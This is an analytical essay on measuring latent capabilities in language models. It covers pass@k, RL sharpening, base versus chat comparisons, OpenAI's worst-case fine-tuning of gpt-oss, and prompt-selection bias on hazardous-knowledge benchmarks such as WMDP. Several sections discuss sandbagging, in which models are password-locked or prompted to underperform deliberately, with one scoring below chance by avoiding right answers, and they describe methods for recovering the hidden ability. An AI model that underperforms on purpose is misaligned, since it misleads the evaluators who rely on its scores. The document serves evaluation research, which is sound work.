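*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of reinforcement learning producing a new ability. The team turned an old factory-building computer game into programming puzzles with an invented syntax, so no solutions could have appeared in pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to learn from. The team then rewarded the model for each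 test case its program passed, and later only for complete solutions. For about 450 steps after that switch, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

Even if the model had the ability before training, it was probably too rare to be useful. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times in a row, so its success rate was probably below one in 4,000. A more serious concern is that the result may not carry over to hazardous subjects, because the method needed a program that awards partial credit, and few laboratory problems come with one. The trained models also kept failing on problems that needed a different kind of solution from the ones they had practised.

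### Counting any success

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers that the base model could already produce. They measure this with pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

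A model can have a higher pass@1 than another model but a lower pass@128. Suppose a test has two problems, with invented solve rates. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 is 16% for the base model and 45% for the trained one. With 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second (1 − 0.98¹²⁸), so its pass@128 is about 96%. The trained model's pass@128 is only 50% because it never solves the second problem.

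Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led at first, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. As training went on, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell. (For programming and visual reasoning the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so only the mathematics results compare true base models.)

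Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They gave the base models no solved examples, to keep the prompts equal, and note that these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies. Solved examples might have raised the base models' scores at small k, where they trailed.

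*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from 1.5-billion-parameter models. One model was tested on 29 grade-school problems chosen because it got them wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, it solved 23.5% of them on a single sample and all 29 within 64 samples. A short training run on a second model, already a chat model, mostly taught it to put its answer in the format the grader expected. The share of answers in that format rose from 9% to 53%, while the share of correct answers, ignoring format, changed much less. Another 2,000 steps did improve the reasoning, raising the share of correct answers from 30.0% to 40.8%.

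That last result fits the opposing argument that short training sharpens existing abilities but long training can add new ones. Sun and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that prolonged reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities on letter-based puzzles where the starting model did badly. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually beat the base model. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, clearly adds ability. Their distilled model did much better than its base model at every number of attempts. Many open-weight chat models have learned from stronger models in this way, so the finding that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities can't be extended to post-training as a whole.

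### Better sampling from the base model

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's existing distribution over answers, a better way of sampling from that model should produce the same results without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with "power sampling", which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if a model's three possible solutions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, an exponent of 4 changes them to 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19.

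Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's output less random, sharpens one token at a time, which can make the most likely solution less likely. If the second and third solutions begin with the same word, that word has a probability of 0.6. Sharpening by the same amount raises it to 0.84, and the most likely solution falls from 0.4 to 0.16. Exact power sampling would require summing over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onward and tends to keep the version with the higher probability under the model.

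With this method, base models nearly matched versions trained by reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and sometimes beat them on programming and GPQA. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main result. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), using a faster method, reports 35.9% on GPQA for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, against 35.4% for the trained version. The reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, though, so the GPQA scores compare sampling with training on a different subject. A model trained on science questions would be harder to match.

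Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains from power sampling on hard problems. It added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, where the models trained by reinforcement learning still led by roughly 10 points, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Long answers also failed more often, with the share of AIME responses that had no final answer rising from 12% to 22%.

Using some of the trained model's tokens in the base model's output worked much better. Both models processed the same text, and wherever their most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the base model generated everything else. Accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules didn't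 reproduce the rest.

The base model needed help at 4% of the points in a solution, which doesn't show that it could solve the problem alone. The experiment does show that it can carry out nearly all of a long solution but needs help choosing a direction at a few points. Those choices depend on the problem, so an evaluator can't supply them with a handful of solved examples. The base model may therefore have most of the ability even if it scores poorly on a few-shot test.

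### Which measure fits which risk

Pass@k becomes useless on multiple-choice tests if k is large. On a test with four options, someone who guesses at random is right at least once in 20 independent tries with probability

1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.997

Guessing at random each time would score 99.7% on WMDP at pass@20, while a model that always gave the same answer to a question would score the same at pass@20 as at pass@1, however accurate it was. On such a test, pass@20 mostly rewards variety, which reinforcement learning reduces. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each problem and found an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model and 3.2 from the trained model.

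Even on open-ended questions, a user without the answer key can't tell which of 20 answers is right. The user asks once, or asks several times and takes the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Its pass@20 is 64%, but the most common answer will almost always be wrong. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the most common answer will nearly always be right.

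Pass@k results at large k are good evidence that the weights contain an ability that further training might bring out, provided that the questions are open-ended and someone checks the reasoning. They are weak evidence of how much help a person would get by asking, so an evaluator who wants to measure that should report pass@1 or the accuracy of a vote. Pass@k is also a reasonable measure for an attacker who can easily test every attempt, for example by running code against a copy of a program. In biology a test can take weeks in a laboratory, so a list of 20 candidate answers with one good one is much less useful, although an expert might recognise the good one.

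### Base and instruction-tuned models with 20 attempts

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. It scored them by pass@20, and this choice of measure matters a great deal to the results. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. With no solved examples in the prompt, the base models did far better on GSM8K. Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% as a base model and 58.2% as a chat model. With eight solved examples, the scores rose to 95.4% and 91.5%.

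On MedCalc, the "few-shot" setting uses one solved example. The table gives pass@20 for the five largest pairs:

| Model | Base, no example | Chat, no example | Base, one example | Chat, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 52.05 | 56.83 | 72.40 | 67.81 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.11 | 60.17 | 79.08 | 76.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.67 | 44.89 | 61.60 | 42.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 62.99 | 65.81 | 78.99 | 74.79 |
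| Kimi K2 | 76.22 | 70.11 | 89.40 | 74.79 |

With one example, every base model in the table beats its chat version. Qwen3 8B seems to gain the most, rising from 52.05 to 72.40 and moving from behind its chat version to ahead of it. But the 52.05 may be a mistake. In all seven question categories of the paper's detailed tables, the 8B base model's results without an example are identical to the 0.6B base model's results with one, so one set was probably copied over the other. The no-example results for two 3B base models also match in six of the seven categories, so I wouldn't rely on any single row.

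The design of the comparison also favours the base models. Munjal and colleagues started each of a base model's 20 answers from a different first token, which guarantees variety. They sampled the chat models at a temperature of 0.05, so the 20 answers would often have been nearly identical. The comparison is therefore between pass@20 for the base models and something close to pass@1 for the chat models. They say they left applying the same sampling to both for later work. The chat models also had to reply in a strict data format, which may partly explain why Llama 3 70B did so badly on grade-school problems without examples.

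By category, the base version of Kimi K2, given no example, led the chat version by 28 points on diagnosis questions, 16 on severity and 13 on risk, but trailed by 11 on laboratory calculations. Clinical scores for risk and severity are often small whole numbers, so a model can get one right by luck in 20 varied attempts. Munjal and colleagues show that large base models can solve most of these problems at least once in 20 tries, but not that a base model would answer a clinical question better than the chat model would.

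### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The studies so far use harmless questions and small training runs. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues used the company's own training methods to test how much additional post-training improves the model's performance on hazardous subjects. They assumed an adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used an extra stage of reinforcement learning to produce a helpful-only version, which refused almost nothing. They then trained two further versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in cybersecurity.

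The biology version learned to alternate between reasoning and web searches. Its training data included biology questions, material made with experts, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers added the protocol exercises because gpt-oss had trailed human experts most on that skill in early experiments. The finished model still scored below the expert baseline on protocol debugging, but it did very well on long written answers and questions of specialist know-how.

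The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 on an internal multiple-choice test of practical know-how, and lower on the other internal tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Other open-weight models often came close on the internal tests. Kimi K2 matched it on practical know-how, and three models were within the margin of error on the long written answers. Wallace and colleagues didn't give any of these other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what open-weight models already offered.

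The researchers had the model answer each question many times independently and took the most common answer, but this voting didn't improve scores on the know-how and troubleshooting tests. *Scalable Power Sampling* similarly found that voting gave only limited gains in a mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that training had already concentrated the model's probability on a few answers, so voting could change little. A base model's answers vary more, so voting might help it more.

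Wallace and colleagues credit most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browsing tool. Refusals were common only on Gryphon Free Response, so browsing is the most likely source of the gain on the other tests. Search results can supply facts that the weights lack, but choosing searches and using the results over many steps takes skill, and gpt-oss had learned to browse in its ordinary post-training.

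The cybersecurity experiment works as a rough control because the original gpt-oss never refused the tasks and browsing rarely helped. The trained model didn't browse in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. The team trained this version on 264 hacking-competition challenges, with a terminal for running commands. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks that require a chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. These results are for models from August 2025 and are a poor guide to newer ones.

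Repeated attempts would have raised the success rate. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to reach a pass@k of 75% on the professional set. They think this many tries could be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code on its own machines, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The small gain in cybersecurity came from a second round of post-training, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on general tasks, so it doesn't mean that post-training as a whole adds little there. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. These problems would probably be worse in a base model. A few-shot prompt can show it what a command looks like, but not what to do when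 one fails thirty steps into a task. This is the best argument that tool use needs post-training, but it is an inference, because Wallace and colleagues didn't test a base model and none of the other studies gave one a browser or a terminal.

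## Unequal elicitation effort

In OpenAI's worst-case study, gpt-oss received extra training that its competitors did not, so the comparison partly reflects how much effort the researchers put into each model. The same problem can affect a comparison between a base model and a de-aligned one. A model's score depends on the prompt, tools and scoring rule, and a better prompt might have raised it. Leaving aside lucky guesses and clues in the questions, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

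*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well with the prompt it gets, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating single words. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because nobody can try every prompt.

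A comparison subtracts one lower bound from another. Let u be the number of points the evaluator failed to bring out of each model. Then

measured D − measured B = (true D − true B) + (u_B − u_D)

In a hypothetical example, the base model could score 70 and the de-aligned model 68. If the evaluator falls 1 point short of the de-aligned model's best score and 6 points short of the base model's, the measured scores are 67 for the de-aligned model and 64 for the base model. The weaker model then appears to lead by 3 points.

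Spending the same number of hours on each model could still leave the base model further from its best performance. A chat model responds sensibly to a plain question from the start, while a base model may need several attempts at prompting before it continues the text as a test.

### What effort consists of

| Kind of effort | Base model | De-aligned chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | Often needs them to recognise the task, so their number and choice matter | Can usually answer without any |
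| Prompt search | Different wordings of an unfinished text | Different instructions and system prompts |
| Samples per question | Answers vary, so extra samples and voting may help | Answers are more alike, so extra samples add less |
| Reasoning budget | May need examples with written-out reasoning | May reason unprompted if it has enough tokens |
| Tools | The prompt has to show how each tool works | Post-training may already have taught it to use them |
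| Further training | Makes it less and less a base model | Can repair damage from removing refusals, or add skills |

Evaluators often give every model the same prompt, which is fair only if the prompt suits each model equally well. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ran six chat models on seven tests with a common prompt and four alternatives. One alternative asked the model to reason step by step, and two others used examples or instructions found by automatic search. Using each model's best prompt instead of the common one raised average accuracy by about 6 points and changed the ranking on five of the seven tests.

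The clearest reversal came on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. With the common prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0%. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, Claude scored 35.3%, above o3-mini's best score with any prompt, 34.7%. o3-mini is a reasoning model and works through a problem whatever the prompt, so the common prompt in effect let it reason more than Claude could. A prompt that asks for only the answer letter puts a base model at the same disadvantage against a reasoning chat model.

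Qwen3 4B, the weakest model, improved the most, by 12.6 points on average, compared with 2.3 for o3-mini. On HeadQA, a set of biomedical multiple-choice questions, the best prompt added less than 2 points for every model except Qwen3 4B, which gained almost 6. WMDP biology is a similar test, so I expect prompt search to matter little there for strong chat models and more for small or base models, although Aali and colleagues tested no base models.

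Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, used a program to tune the instructions separately for five models from 2024, then compared the models' rankings before and after. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when two rankings agree on as many pairs of models as they disagree on, and −1 for reversed rankings. Over eight tasks, τ averaged only 0.23. On grade-school mathematics, an open 8-billion-parameter model rose to first place. Agreement was higher on MMLU (0.40), and higher still when the program also chose solved examples (0.80). Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, because the team ran each optimisation once and models with close scores change places easily.

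The effect persists in current models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite initially scored lower than GPT-5.6 Luna and a Muse Spark model on 559 chess puzzles, but scored higher than both after prompt optimisation. No prompt suits every model and test. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with Claude, none of the ten prompting strategies was best in more than 20% of cases.

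This can happen without bad faith. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated a developer who tunes the prompt for one model and leaves the others on their defaults. The tuned model moved up the ranking, though the models in that study convert text into numbers for search and don't write answers. A researcher who built a de-aligned model and uses the base model as a baseline is in much the same position as that developer.

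### Models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators can rarely measure how much they missed, because they don't know the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this by hiding an ability themselves:

1. They took a capable model and a much weaker one.
2. They trained the capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weaker model when it didn't.
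3. They tried to recover the ability without using the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that require a long answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

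The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well short of its own ability, however many solutions it saw. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers, recovered most of the ability in writing and criticising code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

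Greenblatt and colleagues don't report a recovery figure for few-shot prompting in their main results, and their design would have made one unfair. For MMLU, the prompt always contained one correctly solved example, and the training taught the model to answer badly despite it. They consider their models a poor test of prompting methods in general. They also acknowledge that an ability hidden by fine-tuning may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock.

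A newer study does include few-shot prompting, and tests it on WMDP. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, gave four chat models a prompt that told them to underperform and offered an incentive to do so. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. The team then tried to recover the models' knowledge in several ways, including five solved examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on four correct demonstrations. One kind of fine-tuning, LoRA, trains a small set of added parameters, while full fine-tuning changes all of the weights. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, with the first column calculated from the changes they report:

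| Model | Told to underperform | Five solved examples | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.8 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.3 | 63.8 | 48.3 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.8 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5 | 22.4 | 57.9 | not run |

Few-shot prompting recovered about 34 points for Qwen and 8 for Llama. It recovered nothing for gpt-oss and slightly lowered Mistral's score. LoRA raised the scores of all four models, by 5 to 43 points. An evaluator who relied on few-shot prompting would see Qwen 41 points ahead of Llama and conclude that Qwen knows far more, but after LoRA, Llama leads by almost 10 points.

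That smaller lead is unreliable, since the standard deviation between runs was 13 points for Llama and 8 for Qwen. The team's own method combines a small amount of training with changes to a few attention heads that behave differently when the model underperforms. It brought all four models to between 57% and 64%, which suggests that their knowledge was never very different.

Niyigaba and colleagues don't give WMDP scores for the same models answering honestly, so nobody can calculate what share of the hidden knowledge each method recovered. Llama's score of 14.5% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

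Niyigaba and colleagues also retested two kinds of model that Hofstätter and colleagues built from Mistral models for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). On the password-locked models, few-shot prompting did much better than full fine-tuning, reaching 57.8% against 28.2% on the version made from the base model and 51.4% against 17.8% on the one made from the instruct model. The second kind added circuit breaking, which scrambles the hidden states when the password is missing. On these models, full fine-tuning did much better than few-shot prompting on the version made from the base model (58.4% against 26.8%), and the two methods were about equal on the instruct version (29.4% and 28.1%).

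Fine-tuning's poor result on the password-locked models is less surprising if the team again used only a handful of demonstrations, because Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds on multiple-choice questions. The best method seems to depend on how the ability was hidden, which an evaluator of an ordinary model doesn't know, so trying several methods is safer than relying on one. All of these models were also trying to fail or had learned to fail. A base model that continues a quiz with another question instead of answering it has a simpler problem, and solved examples may help it more reliably than they helped Mistral or Llama.

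### Choosing prompts on the test questions

The best score rises as an evaluator tries more prompts, but part of that rise is luck, because a prompt can score highest just by happening to suit these particular questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and attributes it to using the same labelled data both to choose the prompt and to report its accuracy.

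A rough formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose ten prompts are equally good. Let n be the number of questions, and let d be the share of questions that a model gets right with one prompt and wrong with another. If the evaluator reports the best of the ten, the score will be too high by about

1.54 × √(d / 2n)

The 1.54 is the average of the highest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve. The table applies the formula to three of the tests, with invented values of d:

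| Test | Questions | Inflation if d = 5% | Inflation if d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | 4.2 points | 8.5 points |

The inflation is larger when a model's answers change a lot from prompt to prompt. If a base model is more sensitive to wording than a chat model, taking the best of ten prompts for each will inflate the base model's score more. This bias runs in the opposite direction from the one in the earlier example, where the base model lost points because nobody had found it a good prompt. The inflation shrinks if some prompts really are better than others, because the top-scoring prompt is then more likely to be one of the better ones.

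Automated selection has the same problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that generate several rewrites in each round and keep the one with the best score, using the same questions every round. It tested selection sets of 8 to 256 questions and checked every result on 600 questions not used for selection. The winning rewrite's lead was smaller on those 600 questions, by about as much as a model of random noise predicts.

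The remedy is to choose the prompt on questions that don't count towards the final score. An evaluator could set aside part of WMDP, try all the prompts for each model there, and run only each model's best prompt on the remaining questions. Swapping the two parts and averaging the scores would use every question while still testing each prompt only on questions that weren't used to choose it. Niyigaba and colleagues did something similar, using 400 MMLU questions instead of WMDP for their demonstrations and all their tuning decisions. However, a prompt chosen on general knowledge may not be the best one for specialist biology.

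A held-out set also has to be large enough. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that a prompt selected using only a few labelled examples had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by roughly 13% compared with an average prompt. More recently, Aali and colleagues kept the test questions from their two search programs, but the programs had only 35 questions for comparing candidate prompts on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One program chose a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B that scored 56.5% on the test, 8 points below the common prompt.

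Separating the data within each program doesn't prevent selection bias if the best result is then chosen by test score. Aali and colleagues appear to have chosen the best of five prompting methods for each model this way, so some of their reversals may be partly due to the winner's curse. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3-mini by 80.6% to 78.4%, but the confidence intervals overlap. The 13-point gap that closed on MedCalc is far too large for the winner's curse to explain.

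### Which version developers test

The stated aim of the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is to evaluate models at the upper limit of their abilities, through methods such as carefully crafted prompts and access to tools. An evaluator could apply that standard to any version of a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches: prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning a model for the specific capability. Prompting is convenient because the developer can use one helpful-only model for many tests.

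For gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the released model, a helpful-only version and versions it had trained further in biology and cybersecurity. Other open-weight developers have often tested only the safety-trained model. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They think this weakens its conclusions, because password-locked models fell far short of their full ability when trained on a weaker model's demonstrations. Bowen and colleagues noted that Anthropic didn't report how often its "low-refusal" version still refused.

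Base-model scores seem to be rare in these documents. Wallace and colleagues didn't test a base model in the gpt-oss study, and Zhu and colleagues tested only chat and helpful-only versions of Claude. O'Brien and colleagues, not the models' developers, reported the WMDP scores for the base versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. These few examples don't rule out that some developers test base models and publish the results elsewhere. Base-model scores are probably rare partly because testing a base model is inconvenient. It needs its own solved examples for every test, and the results still wouldn't show how the product behaves.

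Evaluators disagree about whether testing a helpful-only model fully measures what the model can do. Those who doubt it argue that a model can stop refusing and still give a weaker answer than it could. Some report that, in their own unpublished tests, jailbreaks or a few examples in the prompt usually produced worse answers than fine-tuning the model for the task, particularly when the request was extreme. They would fine-tune the model towards the attacker's goal before trusting a low score.

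The reply is that an evaluator only needs to check for refusals and get past them, which is often possible with prompting. Fine-tuning may also add ability, but that is separate from whether the model was holding back. Most test questions are also far milder than the requests that seem to cause the problem.

The evidence favours the reply on multiple-choice tests, since Llama 3.1 8B answered WMDP questions by letter about equally well whether or not it refused their open-ended versions. Further training also improved gpt-oss little in cybersecurity, where it had never refused. The reply is weaker for jailbreaks, which can themselves lower accuracy.

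For long written answers about openly dangerous subjects, the dispute is unresolved because the main support for hidden reluctance is unpublished experience. Fine-tuning wouldn't fully settle it, because if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could produce, the resulting score is still only a lower bound. Greenblatt and colleagues expect this problem to become harder to avoid once models can do things that no human demonstrator can.

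## Direct comparisons and the design of a fair one

The obvious way to test whether post-training adds competence on hazardous questions is to score a base model, its chat version and a de-aligned version on the same test. No published study appears to have done this with WMDP. A few have scored a base model and its chat version, usually as a side result.

### Scores before and after post-training

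O'Brien and colleagues give WMDP biology scores for two such pairs. *RedSage* (2026) gives cybersecurity scores for four more, all with 8 billion parameters. The paper introduces a security model, also called RedSage, and a test of about 30,000 multiple-choice questions, one category of which covers offensive skills. The team also ran established security tests, which produce nine scores per model. Foundation-Sec is another security model, built on Llama 3.1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

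| Model | Test | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | WMDP biology, lettered | 67.32 | 66.38 | −0.94 |
| OLMo 2 7B | WMDP biology, cloze | 42.94 | 45.35 | +2.41 |
| Gemma 3 4B | WMDP biology, lettered | 61.04 | 63.86 | +2.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | WMDP biology, cloze | 36.15 | 38.10 | +1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RedSage test, offensive skills | 82.78 | 80.90 | −1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average of nine security scores | 75.44 | 68.52 | −6.92 |
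| Qwen3 8B | RedSage test, offensive skills | 88.23 | 86.16 | −2.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | Average of nine security scores | 80.81 | 75.71 | −5.10 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | RedSage test, offensive skills | 83.68 | 80.91 | −2.77 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | Average of nine security scores | 76.90 | 75.44 | −1.46 |
| RedSage 8B | RedSage test, offensive skills | 88.72 | 89.06 | +0.34 |
| RedSage 8B | Average of nine security scores | 84.56 | 81.30 | −3.26 |

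The two teams did not prompt and score the models in the same way:

| Test | Solved examples (base / chat) | Prompt (base / chat) | Scoring (base / chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, lettered | Not stated | Not stated | Probably letter likelihood for both |
| WMDP biology, cloze | Not stated | Not stated | Likelihood of each answer's text for both |
| RedSage test | 0 / 0 | Plain text / chat template | Likelihood of the options / match on the written reply |
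| Nine security scores | 5 / 0 | Plain text / chat template | Mostly likelihood / match on the written reply |

That makes two pairs on WMDP, both small models and both tested only on biology. None of their scores changes by more than 2.8 points.

Two chat models made from the same base model can differ by a few points. Tulu 3 8B is the Allen Institute's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it scored 69.6% on the full WMDP biology set, 2.8 points below Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, but 49.8% on the cloze version, 3.5 points above Meta's 46.3%. Their table doesn't include the base Llama, so these figures don't show which chat model's scores changed more from the base model's.

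The cybersecurity gaps look larger, but RedSage used different prompts and scoring rules for the base and chat models. On the offensive-skills questions, neither version had solved examples, and three of the four chat models scored 2 to 3 points below their base models. On the nine other scores, the base models had five solved examples and the chat models had none, and the gap for Llama grew to almost 7 points.

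The same paper's harmless tests suggest that prompts and scoring explain much of this. Qwen3 8B scored 78.7% on MMLU as a base model and 73.6% as a chat model, and its score on HellaSwag, the story-completion test, fell from 79.6% to 56.7%. Post-training is unlikely to have damaged the model's common sense that much. Lee and colleagues, who gave both versions of Qwen3 8B identical prompts, found the chat version at most 1.9 points behind on MMLU. The average of the nine security scores also hides large changes in both directions, since the chat version of Qwen gained 12 points on one test and lost 10 on another.

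RedSage itself is more informative, because it shares a starting point with Qwen3 8B. The team continued pretraining Qwen's base model on security text, then tuned the result on 266,000 security dialogues mixed with general data. On their own test, averaged over all categories, the RedSage base model scored 0.8 points higher than Qwen's base model, and the RedSage chat model scored 3.9 points higher than Qwen's chat model. Each comparison holds the format fixed, so the additional 3.1 points come from how the two developers post-trained their models. Tuning on security material seems to have avoided a loss that Qwen's general post-training caused on this test. The team removed training examples that closely resembled test questions, but the dialogues and the test may still cover many of the same topics.

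Extra biology training shows no such benefit on WMDP. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports that biomedical versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 69.0% and 79.2%, respectively, on the biology questions, compared with 72.9% and 80.0% for the ordinary chat versions.

Changes on harmless tests are also usually small. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a collection of Polish exam questions, compares nine models before and after instruction tuning. Eight improved and one got worse, with changes from −1.8 to +3.5 points. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), instruction tuning made every model more confident but had no consistent effect on accuracy. Llama, for example, scored 82.2% on an easy science test both before and after. A fair test for hazardous knowledge should therefore be able to detect a difference of 1 to 3 points.

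Research from 2024 reported that graders rated answers from prompted base models as harmful as those from maliciously fine-tuned models, but a harmfulness rating doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

### Why there are so few

Most researchers who use WMDP want to erase knowledge from a model, and they usually start from the chat version, since that is the one people use. Li and colleagues ran their own unlearning experiments on chat models. The paper on embedding-corrupted prompts reports WMDP scores for 78 general models, including most of the well-known open families of the time, but it doesn't list any base model beside its chat version. Dombrowski and colleagues didn't include base models in their study of refusal removal.

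Some developers don't publish the base model, so outsiders can test only the chat model and versions they derive from it. For example, Microsoft withheld the base version of Phi-4 because of safety concerns, according to *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which compared base and chat versions on a harmless test of population statistics.

Other tests don't suit a base model. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), which introduces Foundation-Sec, used a threat-intelligence test with five parts. The developers judged that most parts need advanced and consistent instruction following, so they adapted two and dropped the rest. A base model can therefore end up with scores only on the parts where it was likely to do well.

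Developers who do examine a de-aligned version may not score it. The team behind the open model family Apertus removed the refusals from its models and read their answers to requests about chemical, radiological and explosive weapons. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) concludes that none of the answers examined was sufficient on its own or added anything to what is on the web. The team left out biological weapons because it considered them beyond the attacker it had in mind. The review is useful to someone deciding whether to release the model, but without scores or a base model to compare against, it can't show what post-training contributed.

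### A crossed test

A fair test would run every version of one model in every format, instead of giving each version the format that seems natural for it:

| Part of the test | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Model version | Base, chat, and three de-aligned versions made in different ways |
| Prompt format | Completion prompt, chat template |
| Answer | Letter chosen by likelihood, written answer |
| Questions | WMDP, harmless control |

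Five versions in two formats with two kinds of answer make 20 combinations for each set of questions. The unusual ones, such as the base model in a chat template it was not trained on, are needed to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the weights.

Llama 3.1 8B is a good candidate because its base weights are public and two developers have post-trained it independently. Olmo 3 7B would show more of the process. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* lists 13 checkpoints, so an evaluator could see at which stage a score changes. But supervised fine-tuning for Olmo's Instruct model starts from the Think model's first post-training checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed, so the difference between Base and Instruct partly reflects Think's training. The Think models are better for tracking changes by stage because each stage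 follows directly from the one before.

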